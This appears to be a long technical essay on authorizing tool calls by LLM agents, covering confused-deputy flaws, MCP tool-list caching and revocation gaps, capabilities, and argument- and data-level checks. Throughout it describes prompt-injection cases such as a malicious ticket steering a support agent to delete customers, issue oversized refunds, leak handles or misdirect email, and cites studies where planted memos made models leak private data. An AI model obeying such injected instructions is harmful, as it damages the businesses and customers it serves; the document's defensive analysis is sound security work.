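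Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in the system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which confirmed that the compiler could write in that directory, and the output overwrote the billing records.

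The user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. The operating system checked this access when it happened, but failed to protect the file because it checked the compiler's permissions instead of the user's.

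The same thing can happen with a tool that runs other tools. Suppose the shop adds a tool called run_steps, which takes a list of tool names and arguments and runs those tools in order. The support agent often reads an order, refunds it and emails the customer, so the shop puts run_steps on the agent's list to save time. Managers use run_steps too, so it connects to the shop's server under an account that may use every tool. If the support agent passes it the name delete_customer, the server receives a call from run_steps, checks that run_steps may delete customers, and deletes the record.

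*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an exact condition. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a subject and a resource. An agent that accesses a resource for a user is a confused deputy when

(s_user, s_target) ∉ R but (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R

In the paper's example, an employee who may not see colleagues' salaries asks an agent that can see them. In the shop, the support agent takes the employee's place and run_steps takes the agent's. The filter hid delete_customer because the pair (support agent, delete_customer) is not in R, but the server allowed the call because (run_steps, delete_customer) is. The customer record was deleted even though each component applied the policy correctly to the subject it looked up.

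A general-purpose tool can cause the same problem on its own. If the support agent had a tool that ran any database query under the shop's account, it could delete a customer without calling delete_customer.

One fix is to send the support agent's identity along with the nested call, and require that both the agent and run_steps have permission. That would have protected Tymshare's billing records, but it would have broken the compiler, which had to write to a statistics file that users had no right to change. Similarly, refund_order may need to write to the shop's payment ledger, which the support agent should never edit directly. So a tool should use its own authority for its own bookkeeping and the caller's authority for anything the caller names. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred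 capabilities, because a capability both identifies a resource and grants the authority to use it.

Agents can also be deputies for one another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance agent, but doesn't pass on its own read-only restriction. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through.

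Language models may be particularly easy to use in this way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction. It also describes a variant in which an agent without a permission launches a new agent that has it. OpenClaw had a roughly similar flaw, which version 2026.5.12 fixed. According to OffSeq's *GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf*, a new session could start without the list of forbidden tools for running commands, which might have let a less trusted user run commands that the list was meant to block.

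Nested calls are easier to control if each one returns to the harness. OpenAI and Anthropic both let a model write a short program that calls several tools, and the developer must mark which tools such programs may call. When the program reaches a tool call, Anthropic's system pauses and sends the call to the developer's application, which can check it like any other. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* still recommends direct calls for actions that change data or need approval, to keep "a clear authorization boundary". When one tool server calls another directly, only the outer call passes through the harness, so one of the servers must check the inner call.

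### The harness that refuses unlisted names

A defender of filtering can reply that most of these failures happen only when the harness is careless. In a closed harness, the model's output goes to a dispatcher, the code that matches a proposed call to a tool. If the dispatcher has only read_order, refund_order and send_email, a proposed call to delete_customer matches no tool, so nothing runs, even if the model found the name in a ticket or in its training data.

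Common software works this way. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, three popular libraries for building agents. Their dispatchers look up the name the model chose in a table of tools. If the name is missing, LlamaIndex returns a tool-not-found result to the model. The AI SDK, another such library, documents a named error for the same event in *AI_NoSuchToolError*.

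The reply is a good one, but a dispatcher that looks up the name in every call is checking each call when it is made. Filtering determines which tools are in the dispatcher's table, and the lookup blocks calls to any tool that isn't there. The lookup meets Anderson's requirements fairly well, since it is small enough to verify and the model cannot directly alter the table.

A developer who doesn't recognize the lookup as a security check may build it wrongly. Suppose the shop's harness loads all six tools into its table, because several agents share the code, and then filters the list it sends to each model. If a model calls the hidden delete_customer tool, the lookup will still find it and the harness will run it. This is the same flaw as in the Kubernetes server, one step earlier in the chain.

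The developer may also fail to record the refusals. Mellafe Zuvic notes that LlamaIndex reports a missing tool to the model as an ordinary result and doesn't raise a security event. Most refusals are presumably harmless mistakes, but a support agent that keeps trying to call delete_customer may be following instructions in a malicious ticket, and the shop would want to know.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a stricter version of the lookup for MCP. The harness keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server and checks every call against it, regardless of what the server advertised in tools/list. It blocks and logs a call to any other tool before sending anything over the network. It also rechecks the server's clearance at each call, so that one successful connection does not allow indefinite use.

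### Names the model cannot write

Providers of language models can act even earlier by preventing the model from writing the name of an unlisted tool. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. In grammar-constrained sampling, the provider's software excludes any token that would break a given format. When the support agent's model writes the tool name in a call, the software would allow only tokens that continue read_order, refund_order or send_email. Even a persuasive injected instruction could not make the model write delete_customer as the tool name.

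Providers have differed on whether they enforce the tool list. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Takedown* that the interfaces of OpenAI, Google and xAI checked generated tool names against the declared list, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic has since introduced outputs that always match the developer's tool definitions (*Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the name in a call made in strict mode always belongs to a tool that the developer provided or one that Anthropic runs. However, developers have to switch strict mode on, and Anthropic's toolsets for operating a computer or a browser do not accept it.

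Other providers also document guarantees that apply only in particular settings. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* describes a mode called ANY, which forces the model to call a function every time and limits those calls to the declared functions. Its description of the default mode, in which the model may answer in words instead, doesn't mention this limit. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, calls reliably follow the tool's schema in strict mode, but only on a "best effort" basis without it.

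OpenAI also has a setting, allowed_tools, that restricts the model to some of the tools on its list. The developer can leave the full list in place, which saves money because OpenAI can reuse its earlier processing of the same text. The result is the reverse of the Kubernetes flaw, since the model can read about a tool that it can't call. Despite these settings, one of OpenAI's examples of application code still raises an error if it receives an unknown tool name, which seems sensible because the extra check takes one line.

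A guarantee on names covers only the field that holds the tool's name. If run_steps accepts tool names as free text, the model can call run_steps, which is permitted, and write delete_customer in an argument. The shop could prevent this by listing the allowed names in the schema for run_steps, and strict mode would then enforce that list too. A harness that picks tool calls out of the model's ordinary text has no such guarantee.

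### Who else can reach the server

The guarantee also covers only one model's output, just as the dispatcher covers only the calls that pass through one harness. The shop's server has six tools because managers and analysts need the other three, so it must accept calls to delete_customer from some users. Those users' programs connect to the same server, and a developer's test script might too. If the support agent's token leaks, whoever finds it can call the server from any program. The agent might also get around its harness if it can run commands or control a browser.

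The developers of mcp-server-kubernetes had documented deployments where several clients shared one server over a network. Operators relied on the three settings to limit what different users could do. A careful harness at one client would have protected the cluster from that client's model, but not from the other clients.

A server may also fail to distinguish between callers. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines whether MCP servers check authorization once at startup or on every tool call, and whether that authorization is tied to a particular caller. If a server logs in once with an administrator's account and then accepts calls from anyone who can connect, every caller acts with the administrator's authority.

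The closed-harness reply is strongest when nothing else can connect to the tool server. Some harnesses start the server as a private program on the same machine and exchange messages with it directly. If that server has no network address and the agent can't run its own commands, the dispatcher's lookup may be the only name check the system needs. The shop's server is shared, so it has to check the tool name itself against the permissions of whoever sent the call.

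## Permission decided early: cached lists, revocation and unforgeable references

Suppose the shop's server now compares the tool name in every call with the list it last sent to that caller. The support agent can no longer reach delete_customer by guessing the name. But the comparison gives the right answer only if premise 2 holds, meaning the agent's permissions haven't changed since the server made the list.

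### The gap between check and use

If the server decides on a permission at time *s* and the call arrives at time *τ*, the gap between check and use is *τ − s*. When the shop withdraws the permission at some time *r* inside that gap, the server runs a call that the current policy forbids, although it applied the policy correctly at time *s*. Programmers call this fault time-of-check to time-of-use, and it is the reason for Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks.

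Checking every call also leaves a gap. The shop could withdraw the agent's permission to make refunds after the server checks it but before the server asks the payment provider to send the money, perhaps a tenth of a second later. The server could close this gap by locking the permission record until the payment goes through, though few shops would find that worthwhile. Without the lock, the server's own code still determines how long the gap lasts, whereas the age of a tool list depends on how long the caller keeps it.

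### MCP without sessions

Before July 2026, an MCP client opened with a handshake, and the server could give it a session identifier to send with later requests. The protocol then removed both, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists these removals first. In *Governance as Infrastructure*, Nwodo and Garg (2026) point out that a server that tied the caller's identity and permissions to the session can no longer authorize the caller once and reuse that decision for every later call.

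When a server decided permissions at the start of a session, its developer had no way to know how long they would last. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until they closed. A permission might therefore have lasted a second with one client and a week with another.

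The companion proposal from Model Context Protocol removed the handshake. According to its security notes, every request must therefore be independently authenticated and authorized, which is very close to Saltzer and Schroeder's rule.

The July version also moved some decisions from the list to the call. Alexander describes a database server with a connect_database tool. Before, calling it could add two more tools, query and list_tables, to the list. The new version forbids lists that change as a side effect of another request, so the server now lists all three tools from the start. The query tool takes a connection ID as an argument, and a call without a valid one fails. Under the old rules, the shop could also have added refund_order to the list only after the agent opened a ticket. Now the tool stays on the list, and the server has to check the ticket ID in each call.

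Few developers seem to have depended on sessions. Alexander had a language model classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, and 90% of them did not use the session ID in their own code. 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.5% tied authentication data to it. Companies' private servers may well differ, since they are more likely to have permissions worth storing.

One motive for the change was to let clients store tool lists. When a list could differ between sessions, each subagent had to fetch it again from each server, so 20 subagents using five servers made 100 requests. Now the parent agent can fetch five lists and share them with subagents that use the same credentials. To support this, each list result carries two fields. The cacheScope field marks the list as public or private, and ttlMs gives a lifetime in milliseconds. By the formula in Model Context Protocol's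 *Caching*, a stored list is fresh while

now < t_received + ttlMs

where t_received is the time at which the client received it. The specification describes the lifetime as a freshness hint. The server may change its tools before the lifetime ends, and a client that uses the stored list in the meantime is following the rules.

### A refund permission withdrawn at 10:02

Suppose the support agent's harness receives its list at 10:00 with a ttlMs of 300,000 (five minutes). At 10:02 the shop's manager notices odd refunds and withdraws the agent's refund permission.

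| Time | Event | May the agent make refunds? | Is refund_order on the stored list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The harness receives the list | Yes | Yes |
| 10:02 | The manager withdraws the permission | No | Yes |
| 10:03 | The agent calls refund_order | No | Yes |
| 10:05 | The stored list expires | No | Yes, until the harness fetches a new one |

The list is fresh but wrong for

t_received + ttlMs − r = 300 − 120 = 180 seconds

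If filtering is the shop's only control on who may use the tool, the refund at 10:03 goes through. If refund_order enforces the two spending limits and the agent has made no refunds yet that day, the agent could pay out 200 euros before 10:05, in four refunds of 50. Those four calls take a few seconds, and a tool like delete_customer can do its damage in one, so a lifetime of one minute would make a bad call less likely to fall inside the window but would hardly reduce the loss if one did.

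In practice the window can be much longer than 180 seconds. The specification advises clients against refreshing lists in the background, so a client fetches a new list only when it next needs one. A harness that reads the list at the start of each ticket, and then works on one ticket until 10:20, keeps refund_order until 10:20. If fetching a new list fails, the client may keep using the expired one. A gateway can add delay, because the client counts the list's lifetime from when it receives the list. If a gateway passed on a copy that was already four minutes old without reducing its lifetime, the client could rely on a list up to nine minutes old. A long list can also arrive in several pages with separate lifetimes, and a client that stores them may hold a combination that was never correct at any one time.

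The official Python software is stricter than the specification requires. Servers built with it give every list a lifetime of zero by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*. Its client never falls back on an expired list when a refresh fails, and it caps lifetimes at 24 hours. That cap is sensible for a cache, but 24 hours is a long time for a withdrawn permission to keep working.

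The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced list lifetimes describes the risk of an overlong lifetime as minimal, because clients can ignore the hint and fetch a new list if they suspect a change. This is a fair assessment of the risk to the client. The risk to the server is that a client will keep calling a tool after losing permission to use it, and the client's freedom to ignore the hint makes that worse. The assessment holds for both parties only if the server checks permission when the call arrives.

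With that check, the server looks up the agent's current permissions at 10:03 and refuses the refund. The specification lets a client fetch a new list early after an unexpected error, so the stale list causes one failed call. The server has to consult a current record, though. Permissions written into an access token at nine o'clock would be out of date even if the server checked them on every call.

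Setting the lifetime to zero and having the harness fetch the list before every call would shrink the gap to a fraction of a second. But this amounts to a call-time check that takes an extra request and runs in the client, where a hostile or careless program can skip it.

### Lists that reach the wrong caller

The sharing scope creates a different risk. Suppose a manager's program fetches the full list of six tools, which the shop's server has mistakenly marked public. A shared gateway may store that list and give it to the support agent, whose model then reads the descriptions of delete_customer and run_query. Nwodo and Garg warn that when a server's list depends on the user's rights, a permissive scope leaks information between customers, even though it looks like a performance improvement.

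The security notes in *Caching* warn that callers with different access tokens may share a public result, even one that came from a request requiring authentication. Server developers should match the scope to who ought to see the item. They must also "apply appropriate per-primitive access controls", where a primitive is a tool, a prompt or a data resource, and not rely on cacheScope alone to prevent unauthorized access.

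The last two requirements are mandatory, but they are less specific than complete mediation. They don't mention tools/call, and they don't require the server to check current permissions or inspect arguments. Still, it is hard to see where the control could go except at the call. Once a gateway can answer tools/list from its own store, the server may never receive that request, so the call is its first chance to refuse the support agent. The notes, together with the rule that every request needs its own authorization, seem to rule out a server that only filters the list.

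The private scope is safer but doesn't help with withdrawn permissions. It requires a separate cache for each authorization context, for example one for each access token. At 10:03 the support agent is still using the token it had at 10:00, so the stored list still applies.

The Model Context Protocol's Python documentation calls the scope "a label, not a lock". By default, its client keeps even lists marked public separate for each user. An operator can turn on wider sharing, but then a server that mislabels its lists exposes them to everyone using the same store.

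### What a change notification guarantees

A server can notify clients when its tools change, without waiting for their stored lists to expire. A client that receives a notification should immediately treat its stored list as stale. If this works perfectly in the shop, the harness receives the notification a moment after 10:02, fetches a new list and removes refund_order, cutting the delay from 180 seconds to perhaps one.

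The protocol guarantees much less than this. The specification only recommends that a server send these notifications once it has announced support for them, and the server can send them only to clients that requested them. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a client has to open a long-lived stream and specify which kinds of change it should be notified about. The server's acknowledgement lists which of those kinds it will report. If the connection drops, the client must subscribe again.

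A notification sent while the stream is down is lost. Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions*, the reference page for the Python server code, describes delivery as "fire-and-forget with no replay". By default, the server also ends a stream once 1,024 undelivered events have accumulated. The server gets no confirmation that a client received a notification. If no client has subscribed, publishing a change does nothing, and the documentation presents this as a convenience for developers, who don't have to check for subscribers.

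Some part of the shop's system also has to trigger the server to send the notification. If the manager withdraws the permission in a separate identity system, the tool server may not detect the change until it next looks the agent up.

Even when a notification arrives, the client may not act on it. In *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a thread on the forum of the coding agent Cursor, users complained that the client did not act on these notifications during a session, which was inconvenient because tools that a server added after login never appeared. A client with that fault would also keep tools that the server had removed. In the Python client, a request that coincides with a notification may receive the old list once more.

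These properties are reasonable for keeping menus up to date. As a security control, though, a notification is weak because it works only if the caller stops. The shop withdrew the permission because it no longer trusted the agent's refunds, so it shouldn't depend on the agent's side to carry out the withdrawal.

### Tools that change after approval

Premise 2 can also fail when the agent's permissions stay the same. The shop approved the agent's use of a tool called send_email, but the name only points to code, which somebody can change.

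Invariant Labs' fingerprints, described earlier, detect a change in a tool's description, but a tool can change what it does while its description stays the same. Suppose an outside company runs the shop's email service and, a month after the shop approves it, starts keeping a copy of every message. The tool's name, arguments and result don't change. The filter correctly lists send_email, and a call-time check correctly allows the agent to use it.

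Nik Kale, an engineer who works on enterprise AI platforms, calls this behavioural drift in a guest article for VentureBeat. Code signing doesn't detect it, because the signature covers the software the publisher released, and a remote server can change its behaviour without changing the signed file. Kale describes a possible attack and cites no documented case, so it is unclear how often this happens.

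Kale proposes a proxy that makes three checks on every call. It confirms that the tool is the one whose declared behaviour the agent accepted, which Kale calls discovery binding. It stops the tool if the tool's server contacts an undeclared network address. It also compares the result with the declared format. Discovery binding would catch a server that advertises one tool and then runs another under the same name, provided the proxy can tell them apart. It would probably miss the email company's copying, because the company's declaration hasn't changed. The network check could catch the copying, but only if the shop can observe the server's connections, and the email company runs the server on its own machines.

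If the shop runs the software itself, a simpler repair is to fix the exact version it approved and require a new approval for any update. With a remote service, the shop can't verify the code and can only limit the data it sends. Checking every call doesn't remove this problem, because complete mediation concerns whether the caller has authority over an object, and here the object has changed.

### The case for capabilities

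The best argument for deciding permission early depends on replacing the names in the tool list with references that nobody can forge. Anyone can type a name like refund_order, so the server has to check on each call whether the caller is allowed to use that tool. Holding an unforgeable reference would itself prove the right to use the tool.

This idea is older than Anderson's reference monitor. *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to a 1966 design by Dennis and Van Horn of MIT for a hypothetical operating system. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, such as read or execute it. The computation refers to an object by its entry's position in the list, and only the operating system can write entries, so the computation cannot refer to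 an object that isn't in its list.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) explain why this is more than another way of writing down Lampson's access matrix, a table of subjects and their rights like the one for the shop. In an ordinary system with access lists, programs refer to objects by names from a shared namespace, and the permissions are stored separately. A program can name a file it has no right to touch, and when it opens a file it doesn't specify which of its permissions it is using. A capability joins the name to the permission, which prevents both problems.

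Applied to the shop, the argument goes like this:

- A call reaches a tool only if the caller presents a reference to that tool.
- Only the server can create a reference.
- The server gives references only to callers that may use the tool.
- Those callers do not pass a reference to anyone who may not use the tool.
- A reference stops working when its holder loses the permission.

Every call that reaches a tool comes from a caller with permission to use it, so the server does not need to check who is calling.

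The first two steps repair premise 1, since the support agent can't guess a reference to delete_customer. They also help with the confused deputy problem. If run_steps accepted only references from its caller, the agent could not make it delete a customer, because the agent would have no reference to delete_customer to supply. The remaining steps are harder to satisfy, especially when a language model handles the references.

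### Copying and delegation

In an operating system like the one Dennis and Van Horn imagined, a program never sees its capabilities as data. MCP has no such protection because everything it carries is text, so a reference to a tool would have to be a long random string that the server recognizes. Miller and colleagues call such systems password capability systems. In *Comparing capability systems*, Karp and Miller (2026) discuss random tokens, such as the access tokens many websites issue, as one kind of capability.

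The real problem with such a string is that anyone who sees it can copy and use it. Guessing it is not a realistic threat. Alexander recommends at least 128 random bits for handles on servers without authentication. At 128 bits, an attacker who tried a billion strings a second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find a particular one.

An old dispute about capabilities depended on this difference. In 1984 Boebert argued that capability systems could not stop secrets from reaching people without clearance. Miller and colleagues retell his example, in which Alice has low clearance and Bob has high clearance. Alice has a capability to write to the low-security memory, and she stores it in that memory. Bob reads the capability there and uses it to write secrets where Alice can see them.

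They answer that most capability systems treat reading data and reading capabilities as separate operations. The system lets Bob read only data from the low-security memory, so the capability never reaches him. They accept that Boebert's result is valid for any system that does not distinguish the two kinds of transfer. A language model's input is such a system, because it holds the shop's instructions, the customer's ticket and any reference strings as one run of text.

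The same distinction determines whether the shop can control delegation, meaning one holder passing a reference to another. In the systems that Miller and colleagues defend, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already has capabilities for both of them. To stop Alice from delegating to Bob, the designer gives her no capability that leads to him. But the support agent must be able to email customers. In a protected system, its email channel could carry text but no capabilities. If references are strings, the agent can email any reference it can read.

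Delegation is also the main reason to want capabilities for agents. Suppose the support agent starts a helper agent to handle a single order. With capabilities, the support agent can pass the helper a reference for that order alone, and the server needs no record of the helper. A server that uses a table of identities needs a new row for every helper, or else the helper uses the support agent's identity and gets all its permissions. Miller and colleagues make the same point about programs, arguing that access lists work well for people, whose names an administrator knows, but badly when the set of subjects keeps changing.

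### Revocation

Critics of capabilities often said that nobody could revoke one. If they were right, the 180 seconds in the shop example would never end. Miller and colleagues call this a myth and describe a revocation method that Redell published in 1974.

Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use Carol for a while. She creates an intermediary, an object that forwards messages to Carol, and gives Bob a capability for the intermediary only. She keeps a second capability that controls it. To end Bob's access, she tells the intermediary to stop forwarding. Bob still has his capability, but he can no longer use it to reach Carol. If Bob has passed it on to Ted, Ted loses access at the same moment.

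The shop's server could do this with refunds. At 10:00 it gives the support agent a reference to an intermediary, and at 10:02 the manager switches the intermediary off. The refund at 10:03 then fails, regardless of what list the harness has stored. The shop has to set up a separate intermediary in advance for each agent it may want to cut off individually.

According to Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, the supposed proofs that capability systems can't revoke access were based only on the arrangement of access rights. Bob's rights are the same before and after 10:02, but the proofs left out what the intermediary does when a message arrives.

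Gutmann (2015) objected to this defence in a mailing-list post that shares the paper's title, *Capability Myths Demolished*, arguing that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" any myth, including those about monorails and communism. The objection seems weaker for revocation than for capabilities in general, because working systems, including KeyKOS and EROS, did use such intermediaries. It is stronger for MCP, where a developer would have to build the whole arrangement on top of ordinary strings.

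The extra step also takes time. Miller and colleagues cite a suggestion to store the result of following an intermediary, so that most uses go straight to the target. But the system must then discard the stored result when Alice revokes the access. Otherwise, it has the same fault as a stale tool list.

Expiry is easier to build. The server could issue references that stop working after five minutes. If it can't revoke them any other way, a reference issued at 10:00 still works at 10:03, and the 180-second window returns. The five-minute limit would at least be firm, because the server enforces it, whereas the client decides what to do about ttlMs.

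### References in the model's context

MCP's handles, such as a shopping basket's ID, already resemble capabilities. Model Context Protocol says they work better than the hidden session data they replaced, because the model can see a handle and pass it between tools. But anyone who can influence the model or read its output may also be able to get the handle.

Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs, clipboards and the instructions given to subagents. Saved conversations also keep them, which helps a user return to a task but is dangerous if somebody else opens the file. In the shop, an attacker could write a ticket that gets the agent to include a handle in its reply. The ticket could also contain the attacker's own handle, so that the agent puts a customer's replacement mug in the wrong basket.

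This kind of theft was possible before the July version, although Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July version made it possible. According to Alexander, the official Python software used to direct requests by session ID alone, without checking that the sender had started the session. Any other authenticated user with a leaked ID could therefore take over the session. The new handles are more exposed, but the old session IDs and Obot's server identifiers were also wrongly treated as proof of permission.

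Alexander agrees with the specification that servers with authentication should check the caller's identity along with the handle, because "possession is not authorization". Google does this for shared documents, so someone who sees a document's ID in a web address or browser history can't necessarily open it. Nwodo and Garg ask for the same check, although they call a handle a capability, contrary to the specification. A server without authentication has no identity to check, so the handle, a random string, has to serve as a password with a limited lifetime.

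Checking the caller's identity as well makes a leaked reference useless to outsiders, but it gives up much of the benefit of delegation. If the server accepts a refund reference only from the support agent, the helper agent can't use it under its own credentials until somebody registers the helper.

Another option is to keep the references away from the model. The harness can hold the random strings in a private table and let the model write only "refund_order", which the harness replaces with the matching string before it sends the call. The model can't reveal a string it has never read, so it can't give anyone else access to the tool, though it could still misuse the refund tool on an attacker's behalf. This closely resembles the 1966 design, in which a program used a position in its list and never handled the capability itself. A closed harness already does much of this if its dispatcher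 looks up names in a table that the model can't alter.

### Whether checking the reference is enough

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule requires a check for authority at every access but doesn't prescribe what counts as authority. On each call, a capability system looks for the entry in the caller's list, or looks up the random string, and refuses the call if there is no match. If the policy is that whoever holds a valid reference may use the tool, this lookup is a complete check, so a capability system can satisfy complete mediation without checking the caller's identity.

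However, the shop's policy applies to a particular agent. Looking up the reference shows that it is genuine and still works. Only if the reference has never leaked does the lookup also show that the support agent sent the call. An operating system that keeps capabilities separate from data can make that a reasonable assumption. Miller and colleagues criticize researchers who added further access checks to capability systems, arguing that the checks addressed problems that did not exist. But a string that passes through a model's context can leak, so the shop's server should also check the caller's identity.

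Capabilities are a better basis for deciding permission early than a list of names, but the server must still check each call. Suppose it decides at 10:00 which agents receive a reference for refunds. When a call arrives at 10:03, it still has to look up whether that reference is valid.

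## Allowed tools used for forbidden actions: arguments and call sequences

Suppose a ticket leads the support agent to call refund_order for 5,000 euros. The tool is on the agent's list, and the agent has lost no permissions since the server made that list, so premises 1 and 2 hold. The shop's policy still forbids the refund, so premise 3, that permission depends only on the tool, is false.

### What a list of names cannot express

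A tool list can only allow or block a whole tool, but the shop's policy allows a refund of 30 euros and forbids one of 5,000. A system that relies on the list runs both calls if refund_order is on it and blocks both if it is not. One decision is wrong either way, and a more up-to-date list would not help. The same problem affects send_email, since the agent may write to the customer whose ticket is open but not to a stranger.

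A rule that checks the arguments can tell these calls apart. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a gateway that evaluates each tool call against its customers' policies. This feature became generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Operators write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language whose rules can refer to the caller, the tool and the arguments. The example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to let only a user named John make refunds, and only of $500 or less. But its rule requires the amount to be below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake blocks a refund that should be allowed, but it would be just as easy to write a rule that allows one that should be blocked.

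### Splitting a tool into narrower ones

A developer who wants filtering the tool list to be enough can change the tools instead. Premise 3 holds for a tool if the same policy decision applies to every call the tool can carry out. The shop could therefore group the possible calls to refund_order by decision and create a separate tool for each group.

This works best when the narrower tool doesn't take the risky argument. Suppose the shop replaces send_email with reply_to_customer, which takes only the text of the message. The harness passes the open ticket's number to the server, and the server looks up the customer's address. The model can't write to a stranger because the tool has no field for an address. If the model supplied the ticket number, it could still write to the wrong customer by giving the number of somebody else's ticket.

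Amounts are harder to remove, because a refund tool capped at 50 euros still has to check the amount on every call. The consultancy Xebia describes an expense system with separate tools for approving small, medium and large expenses. Each tool's description states which amounts it covers, and the model usually follows it, but Xebia still adds a rule that stops the small-expense tool from approving expenses of 50 or more. The shop could avoid checking the amount with a tool that always refunds the standard delivery fee. It could even offer 50 tools, one for each whole-euro amount up to 50, which would satisfy premise 3 but make the tool list absurdly long.

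Splitting also makes the remaining checks easier to write. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google that checks an agent's calls against a policy written for the user's task. They point out that a rule can easily constrain the recipient and amount given to a tool for sending money, but no simple comparison can determine whether a program given to a tool for running Python code does what the user wanted. The shop's run_query tool has the same problem.

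### Trusted values that nobody authorized

The 50-euro limit is the same for every ticket, but the correct recipient varies from email to email. Many defences against prompt injection check the provenance of such arguments, meaning where their values came from. A provenance check blocks the call if the agent copied the email address from an untrusted web page.

A value from a trusted source can still be wrong. While answering Alice's ticket, the support agent might send the reply to Bob, whose address it found in the shop's own order records. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane call such values trusted-but-unauthorized in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (conference paper, due February 2027). In their example, a user asks an agent to send a summary to the user's manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory.

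Their system, IntentFlow, sits between the model and its tools and handles each request as follows:

1. A separate language model turns the user's request into an intent contract, which lists what the user authorized, such as the action, the recipient or the file. A directory compiled by hand translates phrases like "my manager" into addresses.
2. When the agent proposes a call, IntentFlow traces each argument to its source, which may be the user's request, an internal document or an injected one.
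3. IntentFlow looks up each argument's role. An argument is authority-bearing if changing it could change whom or what the call reaches, as with the recipient of an email. The subject and body count as content.
4. IntentFlow blocks the call if an authority-bearing value matches neither the contract nor the wording of the request. Otherwise, depending on its settings, it allows the call, rewrites a content value or asks the user to confirm.

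Ameur and colleagues define an argument *a* with value *v* as safe, given the intent *I* and the provenance policy *P*, if and only if

IntentAuthorizes(v, a, I) ∧ ProvenanceAllowed(v, role(a), P)

A provenance-only check tests just the condition on the right. The researchers compared the two approaches on 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from trusted internal material and on 50 harmless tasks. They also tested a check modelled on CaMeL, an earlier defence against prompt injection.

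| Check | Attacks that ran, of 50 | Harmless tasks rejected, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance only | 50 | 0 |
| CaMeL-style | 0 | 16 |
| IntentFlow | 0 | 0 |

The provenance-only result is almost true by definition, because the researchers chose attacks whose values came from trusted sources. The CaMeL-style check is the researchers' own simplified version of CaMeL. It accepts a value only if the value appears word for word in the request, so it rejected harmless tasks in which the user referred to a person or an online service by an alias. IntentFlow avoided those errors by looking up the aliases.

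On a broader set of 200 attacks, 101 succeeded against the provenance-only check and 24 against IntentFlow. None of the 134 attacks on an authority-bearing argument succeeded against IntentFlow. The 24 that succeeded all changed content, such as the subject of an email, so an attacker could still put a phishing message in an email to the right customer.

IntentFlow got these results after the researchers gave it correct intent contracts, told it which documents were injected, and declared each argument's role in advance. A deployed system would probably do worse. When IntentFlow had to infer the roles for unfamiliar tools, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing arguments, and a missed argument skips the strict check. In a separate test with online services that were hard to identify, it ran only 14 of 30 harmless tasks when it couldn't ask the user to confirm. The shop has an easier problem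 because the open ticket already records who the customer is, so the server can look up the permitted recipient without a language model.

### Private data in a permitted call

Even a call to the right recipient can contain data that the agent is allowed to read but should not send there. Suppose the shop adds a tool that sends customer feedback to an outside research company. The support agent needs to read customers' home addresses to deal with missing parcels, but it isn't allowed to include them in the feedback.

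In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respect this distinction. They asked five DeepSeek and Claude models to draft a product offer in 120 sessions with invented customer profiles. In most sessions, a planted memo claimed that the offer had to include the customer's age, gender, income and occupation. The models copied at least one of these values into the tool's arguments in 60 sessions. Instructions to withhold the data reduced leaks, but models still leaked data in 40 of the 90 sessions with such an instruction, and in 8 of the 30 with the strictest wording. Newer models may well leak less, but these results are another reason to keep the rule outside the prompt.

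Dong and colleagues therefore built a monitor that examines each call after the model writes it and before the tool runs:

1. The monitor looks up the tool's registered destination and permitted fields. It rejects unknown tools and fields that the tool should not receive.
2. It searches every value in the arguments, including nested ones, for protected data. It recognizes exact copies, planted marker values, and the results of registered calculations, such as a customer category computed from income.
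3. For each match, it checks whether the policy allows that data to go to this field and destination for the current purpose. The purpose comes from the running task, so the model can't change it by claiming another one.
4. It applies the most restrictive result. In order of strictness, it can block the call, ask for confirmation, transform the value, remove the value, or permit the call.
5. If it has changed the arguments, it checks that they still fit the tool's format. If a person confirms the call, the approval applies only to those exact arguments, so any later change cancels it.

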